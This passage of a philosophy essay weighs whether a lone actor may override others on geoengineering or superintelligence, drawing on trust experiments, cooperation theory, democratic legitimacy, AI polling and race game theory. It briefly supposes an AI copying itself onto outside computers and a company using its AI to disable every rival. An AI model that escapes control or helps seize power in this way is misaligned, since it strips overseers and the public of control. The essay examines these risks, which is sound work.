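In the trapdoor version, flipping a switch drops the stranger onto the tracks. The smaller difference suggests that only part of the distrust was a reaction to physical violence. In another study, with 292 participants, Everett and colleagues found that people thought better of the moral character of someone who would push if that person had found the decision very difficult, but they still didn't send that person significantly more money.

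These participants didn't seem merely to prefer people who agreed with them, because those who would have pushed the stranger themselves showed no consistent preference. The entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a successful 2017 replication by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets, though both later contributed to work that complicated the result.

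In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), participants imagined a doctor in a military hospital where gas is leaking into a room full of patients. The doctor can save them by venting the gas into a room with a single soldier. The 930 participants analysed each played eight trust games with partners whose answers they knew. Those who would have vented the gas gave about 2.7 more credits, out of ten, to a partner who agreed with them than to one who would have refused. Those who would have refused gave about 1.5 fewer credits to a partner who would vent the gas than to one who would refuse. Most participants favoured venting, so on average they trusted partners who made that consequentialist choice more.

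Bostyn and colleagues excluded a third of their original sample, mostly for failing a comprehension question that may have been confusing, but the full sample gave much the same results. Their main study used only one basic dilemma. In a smaller pilot, they found the same preference for like-minded partners in the footbridge case, where Everett and colleagues had not found it.

So a willingness to sacrifice some people for others creates distrust among those who would have decided differently, not among everyone. This is a problem for someone acting alone, because the twentieth state would afterwards most need the trust of the nineteen that voted against the aerosols. Games played for a few cents can't show how governments would respond, but they give no reason to expect that a good explanation would win over those who had objected.

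Consequentialism also involves caring equally about everyone's welfare, including that of strangers abroad. People find this much more attractive than accepting harm to some people in order to help more. Psychologists call the first idea "impartial beneficence" and the second "instrumental harm". *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* measures them separately, because someone can accept one without the other. The paper's hypothesis was that people would be more willing to accept instrumental harm after living through the COVID-19 pandemic, but it found no difference between samples collected before and after the pandemic.

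Everett and a large international team studied both ideas in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), an experiment with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries. In dilemmas about the pandemic, participants had less trust in leaders who supported sacrificing some people to save more, and more trust in leaders who supported helping everyone equally. If the same is true of the aerosols, a state would lose trust for accepting the failure of another country's harvests in order to help everyone else, but would lose little for caring about the whole planet.

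### When everyone does their best and the group does worse

Trust is valuable partly because it lets people do things together that none of them could do alone. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan used an example to show what can go wrong without it. Two people each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers measure how good each result is for the world.

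| | The second person pushes | The second person doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| The first person pushes | 10 | 0 |
| The first person doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Each has done the best act available, because pushing alone would have reduced the result from 6 to 0. Both have therefore satisfied act consequentialism, yet the result is 4 worse than if both had pushed. Pushing together would also have satisfied act consequentialism, so the theory doesn't help them reach the better result.

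Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, describes a version close to the aerosol case. Two industrialists each own a supply of a chemical that would reverse global warming if both released it. If neither does, millions will die. But the chemical is safe only in large quantities, so if just one releases it, the result will be far worse than the warming.

A little trust is enough to solve Regan's version. If the first person thinks the second will push with probability p, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has one of 6(1 − p), so pushing is better whenever p is above 37.5%. People who regularly act together can easily be that confident in one another, but two strangers who each expect the other not to push will not push either, and will get 6 instead of 10.

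Regan's solution is a theory he calls cooperative utilitarianism. Very roughly, each person should be willing to cooperate with whoever else is willing, and the cooperators should then produce the best result they can together, given what the others will do. Two cooperators will both push, but a cooperator whose partner refuses to push won't push either, which avoids the outcome worth 0. This makes Regan's theory safer than a rule of always doing one's part in the best plan.

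Dietz thinks Regan's account is still incomplete. If both people are stubborn and neither will push whatever the other does, Regan can criticize their motives but has to say that each acts rightly in not pushing. Dietz finds it obvious that they should have pushed. His explanation is that together they had a reason to push, even though neither had one alone. In his view, one person has a reason to do their part only if the others will do theirs. If two people ought to paint a house together and one abandons the project, it is pointless for the other to keep mixing paint. He suggests that a group's reasons to do good may never change what any single member ought to do. This limits how much his account can help the industrialists, because each of them still has to find out what the other will do.

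In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked the related question of whether a moral theory can defeat itself. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them are worse achieved than if no one did. Self-interest is self-defeating in this way in the prisoner's dilemma, where two selfish people both refuse to help each other and both end up worse off. Two consequentialists would both help, because they share the aim of making things go as well as possible. Regan's example shows a lesser fault in consequentialism. People who all follow the theory may reach the best result, but the theory alone doesn't ensure that they will.

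Parfit also considered cases where each person can say that their own act made no difference. Dietz describes a firing squad of two in which either bullet alone would have killed the victim, so the victim would have died even if one shooter hadn't fired. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. If he is right, neither of two cautious AI companies can excuse itself merely by pointing out that the other would have gone ahead anyway. But his proposal applies less easily to a careful company that joins the race to make it safer, since that company claims to be reducing the harm.

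### The altruist's dilemma

With more than two people, even a reasonable amount of trust may not be enough. Max Khan Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* tells a story about Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible and hopes to work for political reform. An organization that advises altruists tells him that the reforms would be extremely valuable but are unlikely to succeed, because they need many people's help. It says he would do more good by earning a lot of money and giving it away. Henry agrees, until he notices that his most talented and idealistic friends have all received the same advice. The reforms are unlikely to succeed mainly because people like Henry and his friends expect them to fail.

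Suppose there are ten such graduates. A reform worth 100 needs all ten, but each could instead do good worth 1 by donating, for a total of 10 if they all donate. If Henry has no idea what the other nine will do and treats each one's choice as a coin toss, the chance that all nine will join is 1 in 512.

> Henry joins: 100/512 = 0.2
>
> Henry donates: 1

So he donates, and so does everyone else who reasons this way. Joining is better only if he thinks each of the others is at least 60% likely to join. Some game theorists also object to treating the others' choices as coin flips, because Henry knows that they are reasoning about the same problem.

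Defenders of effective altruism answer the complaint that they neglect politics by saying that their principles already recommend political reform if it would do the most good. Hayward replies that this is circular, because whether reform would do the most good depends on how many people pursue it as a result of act-consequentialist reasoning.

He concludes that people who want to do good have two kinds of reasons. One is to do whatever is best given what others are likely to do. The other, which he calls a team reason, is to play one's part in the best outcome the group could achieve. Neither is always better. If most of his friends ignore the team reason, Henry will waste his career by following it, but if everyone waits until they can predict that the others will follow it, nobody will start. For the same reason, several AI companies could keep racing even though each would stop if the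 rest did.

Hayward wants institutions and social norms to bring the two kinds of reasons together. If a movement, a profession or a treaty makes cooperation normal, Henry can expect the others to join, and then joining is best both for him as an individual and for the group. Hayward also warns about altruistic free-riders, who leave a joint effort because they have found a better use of their time. One or two leaving may do no harm, but if many leave, nobody can rely on anybody. On this view, even people who calculate perfectly may need commitments, because a commitment lets them reach a result they otherwise couldn't.

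### Rules, exceptions and collapse

Rule consequentialists can respond to Regan's problem with a rule requiring everyone to push. If everyone accepted it, the result would be 10. But Dietz objects to any theory that tells people to do their part whatever happens. If only one person pushes, the result is 0, and if only one industrialist releases the chemical, the result is a catastrophe. Many rule consequentialists therefore add an exception for preventing disaster. This answers the objection but creates another problem, because people who want to act alone on a dangerous technology nearly always believe they are preventing a disaster.

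Some people who care about results treat a few rules as firm limits. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* calls them "constraint consequentialists" and gives the example of a rule against assassinating elected leaders. A bad leader's policies might kill thousands, so an assassination could appear to do more good than harm. But somebody with a gun always thinks the current leader is that bad, so without the rule every leader would face constant attempts and the country would collapse or become a police state. The reasoning resembles the unilateralist's curse, but the remedy is a flat prohibition. According to *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs*, a reply to the essay, it was prompted by a dispute in the AI safety movement between people who want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race and people who want to pause or ban the research.

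The philosopher David Lyons raised a more basic difficulty in 1965. If breaking a promise would do more good in some case, a consequentialist has reason to add an exception for cases like it to the rule that people must keep their promises. The same argument applies to each further case, until the rule requires only that people do whatever has the best results. If a rule consequentialist refuses to add the exceptions, act consequentialists complain of "rule worship", which means following a rule even when doing so predictably does harm.

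One reply is that an exception has to be judged by what would happen if everyone accepted it. A state that breaks the aerosol pact once, for a good reason, may do little damage. A rule that lets any state break a pact when it sees a good reason does much more, because no state could then rely on any pact. Hayward replies that the complaint about rule worship assumes that people always get the best results by each choosing the best act open to them, which his altruist's dilemma puts in doubt. Together, these replies make a good case for firm commitments in general. They make a weaker case for keeping an agreement when someone knows that the others have already kept their side, that breaking it now would do more good, and that nobody will ever find out.

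### Secret, final and world-ending choices

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that an act may be right if it is done secretly, even though it would be wrong to do it openly or recommend it to others. He added that utilitarians should generally keep this opinion secret too. Some modern utilitarians, including Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, accept, as he did, that people might act better if they didn't believe in utilitarianism.

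Christiano's rule allows no such exceptions, because he pretends that everyone will know what he does. He admits that his reasons for pretending this don't apply in an extreme case, where nobody will learn of the act, nobody could have predicted it, and nobody has dealt with the actor or anyone similar. But he argues that real cases are hardly ever extreme in all these ways at once. That is especially plausible for large technological projects, which need staff, suppliers and money.

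Sidgwick's view is also hard to keep hidden. Anyone who learns that a government accepts it will discount the government's assurances, including the honest ones. Hayward makes a different objection, about the organization that advised Henry. It might consider telling its followers that politics was the best choice for each of them even if it wasn't. But they would follow the advice only if they could see that it was rational. And if it really is best for them all to go into politics, he argues, they must already have had a reason to do so, which the organization could have explained openly.

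A consequentialist can also be too sensitive to what other people think. In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman asks how Christiano's rule would apply to someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. The neighbours would be appalled to know that this was the kind of person who hid Jews. Christiano replied that people need only imagine revealing that they would be subversive if they were dissidents. Hoffman answered that this isn't safe to reveal to Nazis either, since they punish anyone who puts principles above the group. He thinks the neighbours' disappointment should have practical weight but almost no moral weight. He suspects the answer is to separate the cooperative parts of a relationship, where one tries to reveal information, from the adversarial parts, where one tries to conceal it. Some such amendment seems necessary, though an actor looking for an excuse can easily decide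 that its critics are adversaries.

The hardest case is a choice that could save or end the world, because even a small change in the risk of extinction matters far more than an ordinary loss of reputation. But trust may affect that risk too. Suppose a state can lower the risk by 1 percentage point if it secretly breaks an agreement and builds a safer system. There is a 20% chance that the other states will find out, in which case the agreement will collapse and the resulting race will add 10 points.

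> Change in risk: −1 + 0.2 × 10 = +1 point

The secret project makes extinction more likely, although it works and will probably stay secret. It would be worth doing only if the chance of discovery were below 10%. As in any such case, the state that wants to break the agreement would be estimating that chance itself.

A good reputation also takes time to bring benefits. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt note that considerateness matters less to people who think the next few years are decisive than to those who expect to do most of their good decades from now. It matters least to an actor that expects its next act to be final, such as a company that believes its AI will soon let it disable every rival. That company has no reason to fear its rivals' anger afterwards, but it should still worry about how they react beforehand because, as Critch argues, rivals who learn of its hostile intentions will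 race harder.

An argument from trust is strongest when the people an actor might wrong can respond. The other nineteen states can leave a treaty, impose sanctions or release aerosols of their own, so even a ruthless actor has to consider their reactions. A farming village that would lose its rain can do none of these things. A consequentialist must count the harm to the villagers' lives, but if they have no power and no one speaks for them, their distrust would barely harm the twentieth state.

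## The view that those affected must have a say, whatever the outcome

A farming village that loses its rain can do nothing to the twentieth state, so the value of trust gives that state little reason to ask the villagers first. Some philosophers think the state owes them a say anyway. On this view, the villagers could object even if the state had known that the release would make the world better on balance, because their complaint is that someone else decided for them.

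### Knowing best and being entitled to decide

Being right about the results does not entitle an actor to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asked in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate about whether voters know enough to govern.

Patients usually follow a doctor's advice because she knows more than they do, but her right to operate comes mainly from their consent. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but denies that this settles who should rule. If it did, the followers of whichever religion is true could govern everyone else by its teachings, and in practice any church with enough power could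 do the same just because its members believed they were right.

In his view, expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept that the expert really is an expert. He leaves out people whose views are crazy or vicious, such as Nazis. An atheist's objection to Catholic rule still counts, even if the Catholics are right about God. The nineteen governments that decided against the aerosols therefore don't have to be right for their objections to count. A government that puts the chance of success at 60% instead of 80% is plainly reasonable, and it has no reason to accept the twentieth state as the expert.

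Estlund still wants decisions to be good. A coin toss would be perfectly fair, but hardly anyone would think its result had much authority. He prefers the model of a jury trial, which has moral force partly because its procedures tend to reach the truth and reasonable people can see that they do. If a jury acquits a guilty man, a vigilante who punishes him anyway does wrong. A state that loses a properly run vote on releasing aerosols and releases them anyway does wrong in the same way, no matter how good its climate science is.

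The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He wrote that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and he suspected that Estlund's test was close to a circular defence of democracy. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he added that majorities often want to boss people around, for example by imposing a tariff on consumers, and do so without knowing better. Estlund replied, also in Cato Unbound (2006), that some bosses are legitimate, but not because they know best.

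Caplan's point about majorities still holds despite that answer. If nineteen states voted for the release and only the village's government objected, the vote wouldn't obviously entitle the nineteen to take the village's rain. So a right to a say has to come with some limit on what a majority may do to those it outvotes.

Ruling people is also different from doing something that affects them. Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that, for Estlund, a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them, and it has authority if its commands create duties. An AI company that disabled its rivals would be enforcing a ban, so Estlund's question applies to it directly. But a state that cools the planet, or a company that launches a superintelligence, commands nobody, so the objection to them has to start from the risk they impose.

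### Imposing a risk without consent

Anyone who drives a car puts strangers at risk without asking them. If every stranger had a veto, nobody could drive. Philosophers have struggled to describe a right against risk that doesn't forbid nearly everything. In 2003, Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden only when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and the same traffic laws bind every driver.

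The aerosols are a harder case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the release saves 1,000 lives elsewhere but gives each of 100 villagers a 10% chance of starving. An act consequentialist approves, because the 1,000 lives saved outweigh the 10 expected deaths. On Hansson's view, the state must also be able to tell each villager what she gains from an arrangement that exposes her to this risk. It might point to a guaranteed food supply, but not to the survival of 1,000 strangers, because that doesn't benefit her.

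A superintelligence would put everyone at risk and might benefit everyone, so it looks more like driving. But people would not all accept the same odds, and in Bostrom's model the best launch date is earlier for the old and sick than for the young and healthy. A company that picks a launch date trades some people's prospects against other people's without either group's consent.

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leadership. His *Principles for the AGI Race* sets out eight principles for people building dangerous technology. One is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, but ten times might be if independent reviewers have checked the case. For the twentieth state, the expected benefit was 80 and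 the expected harm was 40, a ratio of two to one. With the same outcomes, a ratio of ten to one would require about a 95% chance of success, while the release breaks even at two-thirds.

Saunders also tells decision-makers to seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. For a risk to the whole world, this ideally means involving people outside the United States and finding out what the public thinks, since he doubts that governments directly represent their citizens on a matter nobody has debated. Lack of time or the danger of leaks may limit how widely decision-makers can consult. But he wants evidence of a specific threat before anyone cites secrecy as a reason to consult less, and he points out that officials can ask about hypothetical situations in advance without revealing what is going on. At the very least, he thinks people with no conflict of interest should take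 part in the decision.

Four of his principles are about races. A competitor should write down the conditions under which it would stop, keep accurate information about how close its rivals are, weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the danger of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as diplomacy. He also advises against giving power to anyone who can't be held accountable. He thinks people should notice when they can no longer live up to their own principles, and that the safest default then is to leave.

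Saunders defends these rules as protection against the actor's bias and ignorance, and compares them to rule consequentialism. A state that could see the future perfectly would have little need for them, but the villagers could still object to what it did.

### When the lone actor turns out to be right

Even if the release goes exactly as the twentieth state hoped, whether that state had the right to decide depends on where such a right comes from.

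Richard Arneson argues in *Defending the purely instrumental account* that when democratic government is legitimate, it is legitimate because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2009) opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, "things belong to people who are good for them". Arneson judges a way of deciding by how it works over many decisions, so one good decision proves little. If the model of the unilateralist's curse is right, a world where any capable state may alter the climate does worse than one where states vote.

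So Arneson can condemn the lone actor only as long as voting works better. Crooked Timber's *Democratic Legitimacy and Democracy's Priority* (2013) raises this problem for a similar theory by Jack Knight and James Johnson. The theory would give democracy no special priority if "sinister interests" captured the institutions a democracy relied on.

Joseph Raz comes closest to justifying the lone actor. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if that person would act on their own reasons more successfully by obeying it than by trusting their own judgment. Most people do better to follow a food safety agency than to test their own meat. A state with much better climate science might have authority over other governments for the same reason. Its judgment would have to be reliably better than theirs, though, and Raz made an exception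 for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter reports Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. A financial adviser may give her clients excellent reasons to follow her advice, but she can't order them to. Peter also notes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. The choice between estimates of 60% and 80% for an untested climate project seems to be such an issue.

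The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice and that everyone's judgment leans towards their own interests and experience. A society can therefore treat its members publicly as equals only by giving each an equal say. A lone actor who overrides the result wrongs the others by putting their own judgment above everyone else's, even if it is the better judgment. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), Viehoff likewise argues that people who disobey a law fail to respect the equality of those who had an equal say in making it. Christiano thinks a majority loses this authority if it denies some members their equal standing, an exception that may help the villagers.

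The political theorist Laura Valentini thinks both sides are partly right. She thinks justice itself requires giving people a say when reasonable people disagree deeply about what is just. When they disagree only a little, she values democracy for its results, if at all. Disagreement about superintelligence seems deep. Two people could agree that the risk of extinction is 15% and still disagree about whether the sick may risk the lives of the healthy.

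Most of these theories are about citizens of one state, but the twentieth state's victims are mostly foreigners. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, sets out a standard for international bodies. Such a body needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also respect basic human rights, do more good than feasible alternatives, and pursue the goals it claims to have. Outsiders must have enough information to check whether it does these things and to challenge it. A body can meet this standard without being perfectly just. The twentieth state fails it whatever happens to the temperature, because no other state agreed to its decision or can hold it to account. The proposed coalition to halt superintelligence could meet it if democracies joined freely, but China's signature would not count towards the required consent.

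### Private rules for public systems

AI companies already make decisions for people who never chose them to do so. In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing how its Claude models should behave. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind from any company, but objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a system used in dozens of countries. He distinguishes transparency, which lets anyone read the rules, from democratic authorization, which is missing because the people who live with the rules can't remove those who wrote them.

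In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative, to suggest principles for an AI. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly 50% and put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on their list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 document doesn't mention the experiment. He is right that the experiment shows public drafting is feasible, but a thousand Americans have no more authority over users in Nigeria than Anthropic does.

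Asking people for their views also doesn't give them power over the decision. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, argue that people should be able to shape the goals and acceptable risks of AI systems that affect their lives. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulating people, through consulting them, to letting them decide. If a company collects suggestions but makes the final decision itself, people have only as much influence as the company allows. Similarly, the International Law Commission's rules on cross-border harm let a state consult its neighbours for months and then ignore them.

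Companies may also claim authority by describing the future. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2024. Barkett finds that both present AGI as inevitable and imply that their firms are indispensable to making it go well. Poor and sick people appear in both essays as beneficiaries but have no part in deciding what future to build. Barkett examined only these two essays and didn't study whether readers believed them.

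Some definitions of legitimacy depend on what the people affected believe. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word to mean a widespread belief, among people subject to power, that it is being used rightfully. He warns that even a perfectly safe AI could provoke a crisis if people didn't accept whoever controlled it. He proposes that recognized public institutions make the rules, that officials give reasons in terms local people understand, and that anyone affected be able to have a decision reviewed. Such belief is evidence that someone has an actual right to decide, but not proof, because a company could win it with clever advertising.

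A dispute in February 2026 complicates Abiri's preference for public institutions. The US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company with unusual resistance, but thinks legislatures, treaties and the public should settle such questions, rather than one chief executive's moral fortitude. Yet the department, unlike the company, answered to an elected president. Anthropic's best defence is probably that it was withholding its own product, which imposes much less on others than releasing something does. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, reports a Morning Consult survey it commissioned of 1,976 adults, most of whom thought companies should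 be free to set such limits.

### Asking the public first

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls on governments to ban the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

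The two conditions are separate, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe. The Statement thus turns Estlund's distinction into a policy. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." But the Statement doesn't specify who counts as the public or how much support counts as strong. It also requires public support to lift the prohibition but not to impose it. Its supporters can reply that a ban is easier to reverse than a superintelligence, but lifting the ban would come too late for people who had died waiting for a cure.

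The Future of Life Institute has polled some of the people who would be affected. In its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults opposed developing superhuman AI either permanently or until it was proven safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30% who would never allow it and 34% who would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but this overstates the result, since about three in ten gave none of these answers. The institute was also campaigning on the issue when it ran the poll.

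Independent surveys have found similar support for regulation. In early 2026, 65% of 1,330 adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In August, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible.

People agree much less on who should be in charge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among the other options, people preferred partnerships between countries or between government and business to the US government or private firms alone. Yet 72% of the same respondents had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or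 more out of ten. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, international scientific organizations came first as the bodies that should determine AI's direction, with national government agencies very close behind and companies well below.

Many Americans don't trust the government to oversee AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that majorities of every age group and education level doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggests that this distrust depends partly on which party holds power. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, summarized by the advocacy group Public Citizen, only one voter in ten thought the president should regulate AI.

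Estlund objects to rule by experts only when others have no reason to accept those experts, so a preference for scientific bodies need not conflict with his view. If people knowingly put scientists in charge, the scientists' authority would come from that choice. These surveys don't show that anyone has made that choice, and they covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people a superintelligence would affect.

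### When no suitable authority exists

No body has a recognized right to decide about aerosols or superintelligence for the whole world. A lone actor can therefore argue that it differs from a vigilante, who ignores a court that already exists. This is a good reply to Estlund and Thomas Christiano, whose theories rely on a procedure that people could have respected. But it doesn't answer the villager who asks why she should bear the risk, and it doesn't excuse the actor from seeking what approval it can get. The consent of twelve governments is better than none, and Buchanan and Keohane's standard doesn't require a world state.

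Existing institutions may also be unjust or corrupt. Estlund's theory allows for mistakes, but a jury that takes bribes loses the reliability that gave its verdicts moral force. But a state eager to act will be quick to decide that an institution is corrupt. In a 2004 proposal on preventive war, Buchanan and Keohane suggested holding states accountable for their judgments, whether they call for force or block it. A state that exaggerated a threat would face consequences later, as would one that used its veto carelessly.

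Slowness is easier to deal with, because people can grant authority in advance. Firefighters can break down doors without a vote because a legislature gave them that power years earlier. Governments could decide now who may shut down a dangerous AI and on what evidence.

Future people can't vote on superintelligence, though the decision may affect them most. But nobody elected a lone actor to represent them, and such an actor may be tempted to assume that they share its hopes. One way to represent them is to appoint an official, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but can't veto their decisions. Another way to respect people who don't exist yet is to prefer choices that they could reverse, which counts against both a rushed launch and a world government that nobody could later dismantle.

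The most serious objection is that if everyone affected must consent, any one of them can block a decision. A reckless company could veto safety rules, and a state could veto the treaty that restrains it. Estlund avoids this with what he calls normative consent. If refusing consent to a fair and reasonably reliable authority would be morally wrong, that authority can bind people as if they had agreed. A company with no good reason to reject the body that made the safety rules couldn't escape them by objecting.

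But Estlund limits this to authority and doubts that it extends to coercion or other invasive acts. The twentieth state can't say that the villagers ought to have agreed to lose their rain and then treat them as if they had. At most, they might have been wrong to reject a fair assembly with power to decide on aerosols. That assembly could have heard their case and arranged for their food.

### When others already ignore the limit

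A company might argue that there is no point in waiting alone for public consent if its rivals never will. Scott Alexander considers a similar problem in his essay on "deontological bars", where he looks for a principle behind firm limits such as the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Acting as if everyone would follow the same rule fails, because it would require Ukraine to abolish its army. A ban on being the first to break a working norm would let Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let him exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, since plenty of people online already mislead their readers. He tentatively settles on avoiding whatever would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed so badly that he would be cooperating while his enemies took advantage.

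In the Astral Codex Ten essay, this rule permits what both groups in the AI safety movement are doing. Those who support the least irresponsible company aren't breaking a functioning norm, because the AI industry already has tens of thousands of employees. Those who campaign for a pause may use mass politics, because everyone else does. Alexander is uneasy about the first conclusion, because the same reasoning would let someone work as a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the other guards.

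His rule depends on what the other guards do and ignores the prisoners, who are entitled to decent treatment however many guards mistreat them. Likewise, if rivals disregard the public's right to a say, a careful company may achieve less by holding back, but it still doesn't have the public's permission to go ahead. The company's beliefs may also matter. *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* argues that someone who says something false without knowing it hasn't broken a rule against lying. By the same reasoning, a company that privately puts the risk of extinction at 15% is more to blame than one that sincerely sees no danger.

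### Breaking rules without taking over the decision

People can sometimes act without permission and still respect others' right to decide. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked when citizens of a nearly just democracy may engage in civil disobedience, which he defined as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He thought it could be justified if the injustice was substantial and clear, if good-faith appeals to the majority had failed, and if every group with an equally good case could do the same without order breaking down. Those who disobey show their respect for the law by accepting the legal consequences.

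An employee who openly publishes evidence that her company is hiding a dangerous test result, and stays to face the lawsuit, can meet these conditions for civil disobedience. She breaks a rule, but she gives the public more say. A state that releases aerosols can't claim to be asking other states to reconsider, because the planet will already be cooler when they reply. A company that secretly disables its rivals is even further from civil disobedience, because there may be nobody left who can punish it if its plan works.

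Rawls was writing about societies that are close to just. Harriet Tubman worked in secret and avoided arrest, and Candice Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* (2018) defends some "uncivil" disobedience of this kind. But Tubman gave enslaved people control over their own lives, and the only people she overrode were those who claimed to own them. A state that cites her example would have to explain how it is doing the same for the villagers.

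Emergencies leave no time for a public appeal. Suppose an engineer sees an AI copying itself onto outside computers and cuts the power to the data centre without permission. She can still choose the mildest step that will work, tell everyone immediately, and let others judge her afterwards. They can restore the power the next morning if she was wrong.

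## What models of a technology race say about going first

A country that expects a rival to build superintelligence can act alone by racing to build it first, or by holding back in the hope that this helps even if the rival carries on. People who favour racing often say that "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, notes that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, and disputes that description. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how much each side would lose in a catastrophe that hit them both.

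### One table, three games

Suppose two equally capable countries each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. A country that holds back still builds it, but slowly enough to make it safe. The first to succeed wins, gaining 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the other gains nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80% chance. A winner that raced has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case each country loses L. A winner that held back never causes one. The numbers are invented, but the set-up is a simplified version of the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

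> Both hold back: 0.5 × 100 = 50
>
> Race alone: 0.8 × (80 − 0.2L) = 64 − 0.16L
>
> Hold back alone: 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 0.2L = 20 − 0.16L
>
> Both race: 0.5 × 80 − 0.2L = 40 − 0.2L

These are the expected payoffs to one country for three values of L:

| | L = 50 | L = 200 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 56 | 32 | −96 |
| It holds back alone | 12 | −12 | −140 |
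| Both race | 30 | 0 | −160 |

When L is 50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether the other holds back (56 against 50) or races (30 against 12). So both race and get 30, although both would have got 50 if they had held back.

When L is 200, a country does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so (50 against 32), but to race if it expects the other to race (0 against −12). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. One is mutual restraint and the other is a race that both countries would rather have avoided. (Regan's two buttons pose a similar problem for people who share the same aims.)

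The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when L passes 87.5. When L passes 500, holding back is best whatever the other country does. At an L of 1,000, for example, a country that holds back has only a small chance of beating a rival that races, but that chance is worth more than a 50% chance of winning dangerously.

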